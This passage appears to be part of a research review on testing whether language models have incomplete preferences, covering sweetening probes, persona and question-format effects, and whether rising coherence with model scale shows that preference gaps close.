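No complete and transitive ranking allows the combination in the last row. If the model ranked B above A+ and A above B+, then, since it also ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, it would have to rank B above itself. A model that changes its ranking between conversations should therefore almost never give this pair of answers, however its contexts are distributed, whereas a model that picks at random inside a gap should give it in about a quarter of conversations.

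The drawback is that a model may try to be consistent with its earlier answers, which is why the main probe uses a new conversation for each question. Consistency makes the last combination rarer, so seeing it often would be good evidence against changing contexts. Not seeing it would be weak evidence, because a model with a gap might pick the car arbitrarily and then stick with it. Putting unrelated questions between the two would reduce this tendency, as would having the model answer both in one reply without comparing them.

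The positions of the options should vary independently in the two questions. Otherwise, a model that always answers "A" would produce the same combination every time. The controls must also succeed in both orders, because a position bias stronger than the sweetener could produce the last combination even if the model's preferences have no gap.

The impossible combination also arises if the model's strict preferences form a cycle within a conversation. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found signs of both incompleteness and intransitivity in people's choices under uncertainty. It notes that existing theories usually drop only one of the two assumptions, and that nobody has yet tested a theory that drops both. Language models may also violate both, so a study should repeat the two questions several times within the same conversation. Answers that vary suggest arbitrary picking, since a model with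 a real cycle would give the same circular answers each time.

### How much personas change the ranking

Changes of context can move a model's preferences a great deal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, which of two tasks they would rather complete, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then prompted the models to play characters. When Gemma played an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant.

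A correlation this close to zero means the two rankings are nearly unrelated. If both sets of utilities follow a normal distribution, the assistant and the evil character rank about 55% of all pairs in opposite orders. A study that drew half of its answers from each would find many evenly split pairs, nearly all of them the result of opposite strict preferences cancelling out. Much smaller changes also affect choices. A sentence such as "you adore cheese" changed how Gemma and Qwen ranked tasks about cheese.

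Gilg and colleagues changed the character on purpose, so their results don't show that a model drifts between characters when the prompt stays the same. Studies that vary the system prompt or set a different scene for each question are most at risk of unintentionally averaging over characters.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal activity. Although they trained it only on the assistant's choices, its predictions for the evil character correlated with that character's own utilities at +0.243. A researcher could use such a probe to see whether the internal scores of the car and the money swap order when the wording changes, which would point to a changing ranking. If the scores stay close together, the result is less informative, because the probe gives each option one number and so, like a fitted utility, cannot represent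 a gap in the ranking.

Keeping the character fixed doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models characters with particular priorities and compared their answers to preference questions with their behaviour in strategic games. The instructions produced recognizably different priorities, but the preferences inferred from the questions didn't consistently explain how the models played.

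### How much the answer format changes the ranking

The form of the question can have a similar effect. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wants from a flight, apartment or hotel. In one type of question, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the other, they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

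The answers to both types of question should be consistent. If the person would pay up to $180 for one hotel and $230 for another, and both cost $150, the price of the second could rise by $50 before she became indifferent between them. A model that answers $20 has contradicted itself. Ford and colleagues looked for the dollar values that best reproduced all of a model's average answers, but large discrepancies remained, especially between the two types of question. Noise doesn't explain the mismatch, because they compared averages over repeated answers and allowed for the remaining sampling error. However, their models were judging what someone else would want, and may treat questions about their own preferences differently.

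People's preferences also depend on how they are elicited. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study in which one group chose between a full clean-up of a polluted beach for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000, and 48% chose the full clean-up. Another group filled in a missing value to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up.

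Mixing question formats in a sweetening probe can make an effect of the format look like incomparability. Suppose a researcher asks a model which sum of money is exactly as good as the car, and it answers $3,000. The researcher then offers a forced choice between $3,500 and the car, and the model takes the car. The model may value cars more highly when it has to choose, even though the result looks like a small improvement failing to break a tie. The researcher should therefore use the same question format throughout the probe, including when establishing that the pair is unsettled. Repeating the whole probe in a second format shows whether the unsettled range comes from the model's preferences or from the question format.

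### Uncertainty about one's own ranking

The remaining rival explanations come from the philosophical debate about the small-improvement argument. One is that the agent has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. The student may prefer philosophy to law and hesitate only because she can't tell. In 2010, Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued that even if there are reasons to accept each premise, those reasons conflict, so they don't support accepting all the premises together. If the student is merely unsure how she ranks the careers, she can't conclude from her hesitation that she has no preference between them.

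One reply is to choose cases that leave little room for uncertainty. Someone who has just tasted the apple pie and the lemon sorbet knows how both taste to her now. It's less clear that this works for a language model, since nobody knows how well a model can detect its own preferences.

Another reply concerns how an uncertain agent should choose. Suppose the student thinks that law might be better or worse for her than philosophy, and her best estimates of the two are equal. A raise of $1,000 makes law better than it was, however the two careers originally compared. Her estimate for law is now higher than her estimate for philosophy, so she will choose law if she goes by her estimates. If a raise for law didn't settle the choice because her original estimates were slightly unequal, a raise for philosophy would. When neither raise settles the choice, uncertainty can explain this only if she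 isn't choosing by her best estimates. For example, she might guess afresh each time, which would make her answers look like noise or a hard comparison.

More information should help an uncertain agent decide. The researcher can give the car a make, age, mileage and repair history, let the model reason for longer, and measure the unsettled range again. If the range shrinks steadily towards zero, uncertainty is a good explanation, but if it levels off above zero, a gap becomes more plausible. Nielsen and Rigotti found that many people still reported gaps after learning the exact odds. However, a model may form a new preference while it reasons, so a range that disappears doesn't prove that the model had a complete ranking from the start.

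Cailloux and Destercke think that a missing preference can legitimately be read as a gap in the agent's ranking or in someone's knowledge of it, depending on the setting, but that the choice has practical consequences. If a researcher learns that the model prefers no option on a list to the car, and assumes that its ranking is complete and has no ties, the researcher can conclude that the model prefers the car to everything else on the list. If the ranking may have gaps, the researcher knows only that the model prefers nothing else on the list to the car.

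### Vagueness

The other philosophical rival is vagueness. In a 1997 essay, John Broome compared "better than" with words such as "bald". As the salary of the legal career rises, that career goes from clearly worse than philosophy to clearly better. Broome suggests that for some salaries in between, it is neither true nor false that law is better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

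On a common theory of vagueness, there are many acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Each precise version ranks law as better than, worse than or exactly as good as philosophy. It is therefore true that one of the three holds, although none of them is true by itself. A small raise doesn't change this unless it takes the salary out of the vague range.

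Chang replied that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, which leaves nothing to dispute. But if the student decides to call law "better", she still has to work out which career to choose. Many people find this argument convincing for hard choices, but it depends on what a choice is like for the person making it, which a record of answers doesn't show.

Choice data can't distinguish vagueness from a gap, because the set of precise rankings plays the same role as the set of utility functions in the theory of incomplete preferences. Asking a sharper question, such as which option has the higher resale value, may settle how the pair ranks, but it also changes what the model is comparing. A study can still reject indifference, since on Broome's account vaguely ranked options aren't determinately equal either. To conclude that there is a gap, it would also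 need an argument against vagueness.

### Explanations, predictions and checks

The table assumes that the model reliably picks A+ over A and B+ over B, except where it states otherwise.

| Explanation | Prediction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The even split disappears with more answers | Collect fresh answers, over several wordings; use logits where possible |
| Fixed threshold | A+ doesn't beat A, or at least one sweetened option beats its rival | Run both controls and sweeten both options |
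| Hard comparison between dissimilar options | The share for A+ against B climbs slowly from the first increase | Increase the sweetener in steps; test dissimilar options that have a correct order |
| One erratic option | B is unsettled against many kinds of option | Compare B with better and worse options of other kinds |
| Changing contexts or personas | Each conversation fits a single ranking | Ask both sweetened questions in one conversation and count impossible combinations |
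| Mixed answer formats | The tie and the failed sweetening come from different types of question | Use one format throughout, then repeat the probe in another |
| Uncertainty about the ranking | The unsettled range shrinks as information and reasoning increase | Add detail, allow more reasoning and measure the range again |
| Vagueness | Same as a gap | None in choice data; indifference is still ruled out |
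| Gap | The pair stays unsettled up to an edge on each side, and impossible combinations occur if the model picks at random | All of the checks above |

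## What rising coherence with scale shows about gaps

Nobody has yet published a sweetening probe that compares small and large language models, but researchers have measured how other signs of coherence change as models improve. Measurements by Mazeika and colleagues show that larger models answer more consistently. However, an agent with many gaps can also answer consistently, and most of the trends would look the same whether or not the gaps had closed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that preferences become "more transitive and complete" with scale. If they are right about completeness, gaps are a weakness of small models, and a study of today's largest models can mostly ignore them.

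### Three measures that improve with scale

"Scale" here means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rather than its number of parameters. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to leading commercial models from 2024. Three measures improve as MMLU scores rise.

| Measure | Definition | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in a pair, with both orders pooled | Rises |
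| Cycle rate | Probability that a random triple runs in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x | Falls below 1% for the largest models |
| Accuracy | Share of held-out pairs whose winner the fitted utilities predict | Rises steadily |

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rise in decisiveness as emerging completeness and the fall in cycles as growing transitivity. They take the rise in accuracy to show that larger models choose more like an agent with a well-defined utility function.

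They also trained linear probes, like those of Gilg and colleagues, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity when it reads that outcome alone. As models improve, the probes come close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. Larger models therefore seem to compute something like a score for each outcome before they compare it with another, so they probably don't settle every pair by a separate arbitrary rule. But the score could come from a default that the model uses only because it has to answer.

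The utilities of different models also become more similar with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain this. Models trained on similar data could learn the same values, or the same default for pairs they can't rank.

### Why decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness

Completeness allows indifference, including under the definition in *Utility Engineering*. But the paper's proxy for completeness is whether a model becomes "less indifferent across diverse comparisons", so indifference lowers a model's score. A model that valued all 500 outcomes equally and answered at random would get the lowest possible score even though its preferences were complete, while a model with thousands of gaps would get the highest if it resolved each gap the same way every time.

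Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that it "remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or merely random arrangements". A model that picked a random winner for every pair and then stuck to it would be perfectly decisive, but a quarter of its triples would form cycles. The largest models' low cycle rate rules this out, but it doesn't show that they rank both options in every pair.

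Decisiveness does limit how many pairs can be unsettled. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, against an expected 58.8% for a model that always flips a coin. Suppose GPT-4o flips a coin on a fraction h of the pairs and always gives the same answer to the rest. Then

58.8·h + 100·(1 − h) = 90.3,

which gives h = 24%. If GPT-4o instead repeats one letter on the unsettled pairs, those pairs split exactly evenly and h is 19%. Both figures are upper limits, because GPT-4o may sometimes give the less popular answer to a settled pair, which also lowers the average. They also assume that the average covers a representative set of pairs.

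A model can become more decisive without any change in its preferences if its position bias gets weaker. Suppose a small model prefers the kayak to the horse by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and also has a 2-point bias towards the first option. It picks the kayak 98% of the time when the kayak comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 74%. A larger model with the same preference and no bias would pick the kayak 88% of the time. Order effects become rarer with scale, so this probably accounts for some of the trend.

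### What a cycle rate below 1 percent rules out

The cycle rate also puts an upper bound on the share of unsettled pairs if the model resolves them at random. Suppose its strict preferences are transitive and it flips a fair coin for each unsettled pair. The chance of a cycle then depends on how many of the three pairs in a triple are unsettled.

- With none, there can't be a cycle, because the strict preferences are transitive.
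- With one, there can't be a cycle either. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, transitivity settles x against z, so the unsettled pair must be somewhere else. The remaining option then beats both members of that pair or loses to both, and the coin flip can't complete a circle.
- With two, suppose that x ≻ z and that y is unsettled against both. A cycle requires the model to pick z over y and y over x, which happens a quarter of the time.
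- With three, two of the eight possible results are cycles, which is again a quarter.

The cycle rate is therefore a quarter of the share of triples with at least two unsettled pairs. At a cycle rate of 1%, 4% of triples can be of this kind.

Converting this into a share of pairs requires an assumption about where the unsettled pairs are. If each pair is unsettled with probability g, independently of the others, the share of triples with at least two unsettled pairs is

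3g²(1 − g) + g³.

Setting this equal to 0.04 gives g = 12%. Independence can only be an approximation, since transitivity rules out some combinations. Other arrangements allow more unsettled pairs for the same cycle rate.

| Where the unsettled pairs are | Share of pairs at a 1% cycle rate |
|---|---|
| Scattered independently | 12% |
| Between outcomes that are close together in an evenly spaced ranking | 16% |
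| Within five equal groups, where the model ranks the groups but nothing inside them | 20% |

The last figure is the maximum for a large set of outcomes. In general, if c is the cycle rate, g can't exceed 2√c. This bound comes from counting the corners where two unsettled pairs share an outcome. A random triple has at least 3g² of these corners on average, and no triple has more than three. So at least a fraction g² of all triples contain two or more unsettled pairs, and a quarter of those triples form cycles.

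These limits cover ties and gaps together. The five groups could contain equally good outcomes, since indifference is transitive and so sorts outcomes into groups. They could also contain outcomes that the model can't compare with each other. The limits apply only to the triples that the researchers sampled, which may contain more close pairs than a random selection would.

We can learn much less about gaps from the cycle rate if the model doesn't choose at random when it can't rank two options. The student from earlier ranks careers only when income and interest agree. If the two scores vary independently across many careers, she has a gap in half of all pairs. The table shows her cycle rate under three ways of answering when she can't rank two careers.

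| What she does when she can't rank two careers | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 12.5% |
| Picks the one with the shorter description | 5.6% |
| Picks the one with the higher total score | 0% |

A cycle rate below 1% would rule out the coin flips. It would also rule out the rule about description length, assuming that length has nothing to do with how good a career is. That rule never varies, but it can still create cycles when combined with her strict preferences. For example, if A+ has a longer description than B, and B a longer one than A, she picks A over B and B over A+ because the shorter description wins, but A+ over A because she strictly prefers it.

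Picking the higher total never creates a cycle, makes her perfectly decisive, and lets a utility function predict all of her choices. By all three measures in *Utility Engineering*, she would look like an ideal agent with complete preferences, even though she has no ranking for half of the pairs.

A model that gives the same letter every time is harder to classify, because its pooled answers to an unsettled pair split 10–10. If the researchers draw a winner at random from those shares, the outcome is a coin flip and the limits still hold. If they break the tie with a fixed rule, the cycle rate may be lower.

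### Less noise improves all three measures

A reduction in noise would produce all three trends, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose one model gives three outcomes Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a second model ranks them in the same order but with scores of 8, 4 and 0.

| | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 8, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring outcomes: picks the better one | 73% | 98% |
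| Best against worst: picks the better one | 88% | 99.97% |
| Average decisiveness | 78% | 99% |
| Cycle rate, with one answer per pair | 12.7% | 0.06% |

The accuracy of the utilities would rise too, because the second model's answers match its ranking more often. Yet both models rank the same three outcomes in the same order, and neither has gaps. For a model that answers with a single letter, a researcher could produce the whole difference by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25, which would not make the model's preferences more complete.

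Larger models may differ from smaller ones in a similar way. This is hard to rule out using MMLU scores because MMLU questions, like those in preference studies, have lettered options. A small model that handles this format badly will get a low MMLU score and give erratic answers in a preference study, whatever its values.

### Models that have to do the task they choose

Wang and colleagues found similar trends in 20 newer models that had to start on the task they picked. Many of these models score near the maximum on MMLU, so the researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and on which the models score from 12 to 57.

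One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, such as relationship advice and troubleshooting. Of these, 180 came from Quora. A language model wrote the other 20 to match the essays that models produce when they can write about anything. Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs, and the two questions in a pair always came from different categories. Another experiment used 180 tasks from nine sectors of the economy, in 720 pairs that each combined two sectors.

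On the questions, more capable models had lower cycle rates (r = −0.67 using the logarithm of the cycle rate, p < 0.01) and stronger preferences (r = 0.51, p = 0.02). Their preferences were also stronger on the occupational tasks (r = 0.55).

Wang and colleagues remove position bias when they calculate the strength of preferences, but not when they count cycles, which they do from the raw choices. The order of the two options was random, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose between them at random. A quarter of its triples would be cycles, even if it could rank every task when free of that bias.

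Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias, defined as picking one position at least 76% of the time between equal options. The correlation on the questions weakened slightly, to −0.60 (p = 0.02, 14 models), and the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer significant (p = 0.13). On the occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42, 13 models). They suggest that weak models with large biases may have inflated the trend on these tasks.

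The second result doesn't show that the trend is absent. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so it includes a trend as strong as the one for questions. The filter also removed five of the nine least capable models, and a narrower range of capability makes any trend harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues still consider the unfiltered results more representative. They argue that circular choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or inconsistent utilities, so the source shouldn't matter. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether someone could exploit a model through a cycle of trades. But the source does matter to someone studying gaps, because position bias can produce cycles in a model with a complete ranking. Such a researcher could show each pair in both orders and count cycles only among pairs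 with the same winner in both, rather than dropping whole models.

Reasoning may also explain part of the trend. On the occupational tasks, the average position bias was 101 Elo points for models that could reason before answering and 417 for the others. (A bias of 200 points corresponds to the 76% limit.) A model that reads both options more carefully could lose its bias and most of its cycles without ranking any more pairs.

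The trend on the questions doesn't depend on one measure of capability. Six alternative measures have correlations with the cycle rate between −0.64 and −0.82. But one of these is the model's release date, with a correlation of −0.69. Newer models differ from older ones in their training data, training methods and use of reasoning, and a comparison between models can't separate these causes. Wang and colleagues say they don't claim that any of their measures is the cause.

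### Rankings that don't carry over to other behaviour

A ranking that a model makes up to answer forced choices might have little effect on anything else it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether seven recent models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Their choices were highly coherent, with utilities predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average across the 28 fitted rankings, and at least 88.9% in each. By the earlier calculation, 94.4% accuracy means that at most 11% of pairs could be unsettled and scored at chance.

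The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models compared the texts without seeing the outcomes.

The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). No model did reliably better on any of the four tasks. The judges could detect differences in quality, since texts won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best. This instruction had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The promised outcome could also matter, as texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome.

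Gaps don't explain why the preferred outcomes had no effect, since the experiment compared outcomes from opposite ends of each ranking. The result shows that a model can choose coherently between outcomes without putting more effort into getting the one it prefers. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the fitted ranking guides the model outside the choice task. But the study measured only effort in a writing contest, and a preference could affect behavior in other ways. It also did not include the most capable models or look for a trend with scale.

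Rankings carry over to some other kinds of question. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But these questions still ask for a choice, so a model could use the same default to answer them.

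### Coherent orderings with inconsistent amounts

A low cycle rate reflects only how consistently a model orders the options, and the amounts it assigns to them can still conflict. Ford and colleagues make this point about the dollar values that models gave on behalf of a user. Suppose a model values a second hotel at $20 more than a first, a third at $20 more than the second, and the third at $100 more than the first. Its ordering is transitive, but the two $20 differences add up to $40, not $100.

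The six models each gave values for single items and answered questions about pairs. The two sets of answers conflicted by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2% to 13%.

In these results, coherence doesn't simply improve with capability. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the study, had the most reversals, and its two estimates conflicted in 85% of comparisons, compared with 42% for the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B. But a test finds fewer conflicts when a model's answers are noisy, and the size of the errors suggests a different pattern. The table gives the error, as a percentage of the listed prices, that remained after Ford and colleagues fitted the best possible set of dollar values.

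| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

The three commercial models at the top have smaller errors for apartments and hotels than the three open-weight models below them. Coherence may therefore appear to rise or not, depending on whether one counts conflicts or measures their size. Six models are too few to establish a trend either way.

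The conflicts could come from something like a gap. A short description of what a user wants may fit a range of prices, and the model has to name one. If each type of question leads it to a different part of that range, its answers will conflict even if every price is reasonable. Models may also use different methods for the two types of question. The study can't separate these explanations.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), study decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis. They ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then look for the weighting of different errors that best explains its decisions. For example, a model that often orders treatment when a disease is unlikely acts as if missing the disease were very bad. This method separates mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences, which a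 simple choice between outcomes can't do.

Yamin and colleagues find a "nontrivial degree of internal coherence" in many models, although the models' decisions still fall short of maximizing expected utility. Gaps, noise or inconsistent weighing of errors could all cause the shortfall. The costs that best explain a model's decisions can't show which, because, like a fitted utility, they exist whether or not the model has gaps. The paper also finds that models are poor at describing the preferences their decisions reveal and at adopting preferences a user requests. Neutral answers therefore call for caution too, because a model that can't describe how it weighs two errors may also fail to notice that it has no ranking.

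### Three explanations of the trend

Larger models may be more coherent because their preferences have fewer gaps, because they fill the gaps with a consistent default, or because they answer this type of question more consistently. Different explanations may hold for different pairs of options.

If coherence rose just as fast on questions unrelated to values, the best explanation would be that larger models answer more consistently. A researcher could test this by asking models of several sizes from one family which of two numbers is larger, in the same format as the preference questions. All but the smallest models presumably know the answers, so cycles would mostly reflect trouble with the format. If these cycles disappeared with scale at the same rate as cycles among outcomes, closing gaps would explain little of the rise in coherence. The researcher could also ask the small models each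 preference question hundreds of times in both orders and correct for position bias. If the small models then ranked the same pairs as the large ones, that would show they already had those rankings. The trend on occupational tasks weakened after Wang and colleagues removed the biased models, as this explanation predicts, but the result rests on too few models to be strong evidence.

Forced choices alone can't show whether gaps close or defaults fill them. The student who picks the higher total score makes the same choices as someone who really prefers the career with the higher total. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change which answers the model may give or penalize some of them. If defaults fill the gaps, larger models should be more decisive than smaller ones in forced choices but, when allowed to say they can't rank two outcomes, should say so just as often. They should also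 keep accepting both outcomes from a longer menu, or accept a small penalty to postpone the choice. GPT-4o's answers about saving lives in different countries fit this pattern, although trained caution could also explain them.

A default should also be easier to change than a preference. If larger models fill gaps in their preferences by comparing each option's best feature, much as the models tested by Hosseini and colleagues did for another person's preferences, drawing attention to a different feature might reverse a choice that had been unanimous. It should not reverse a strong preference.

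To show that gaps close, a researcher would first have to find some in small models, using a sweetening probe with all of its controls. The same probe on larger models from the same family should give a narrower unsettled range, and "can't rank" answers should become rarer for the same pairs. Answers to different types of question should also begin to agree. If a model's stated price for a car is $3,000, its forced choices should switch from the car to the money near that sum, and a small increase in the money should be enough to settle a tie.

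Existing evidence on agreement between formats gives this explanation little support. The models Ford and colleagues tested in 2026 gave conflicting dollar values even though they were judging for someone else. In *Mind the Gap*, more capable models' stated values matched their choices in dilemmas more closely, but only when the models could give neutral answers about their values. This suggests that some of the forced answers from capable models are still arbitrary.
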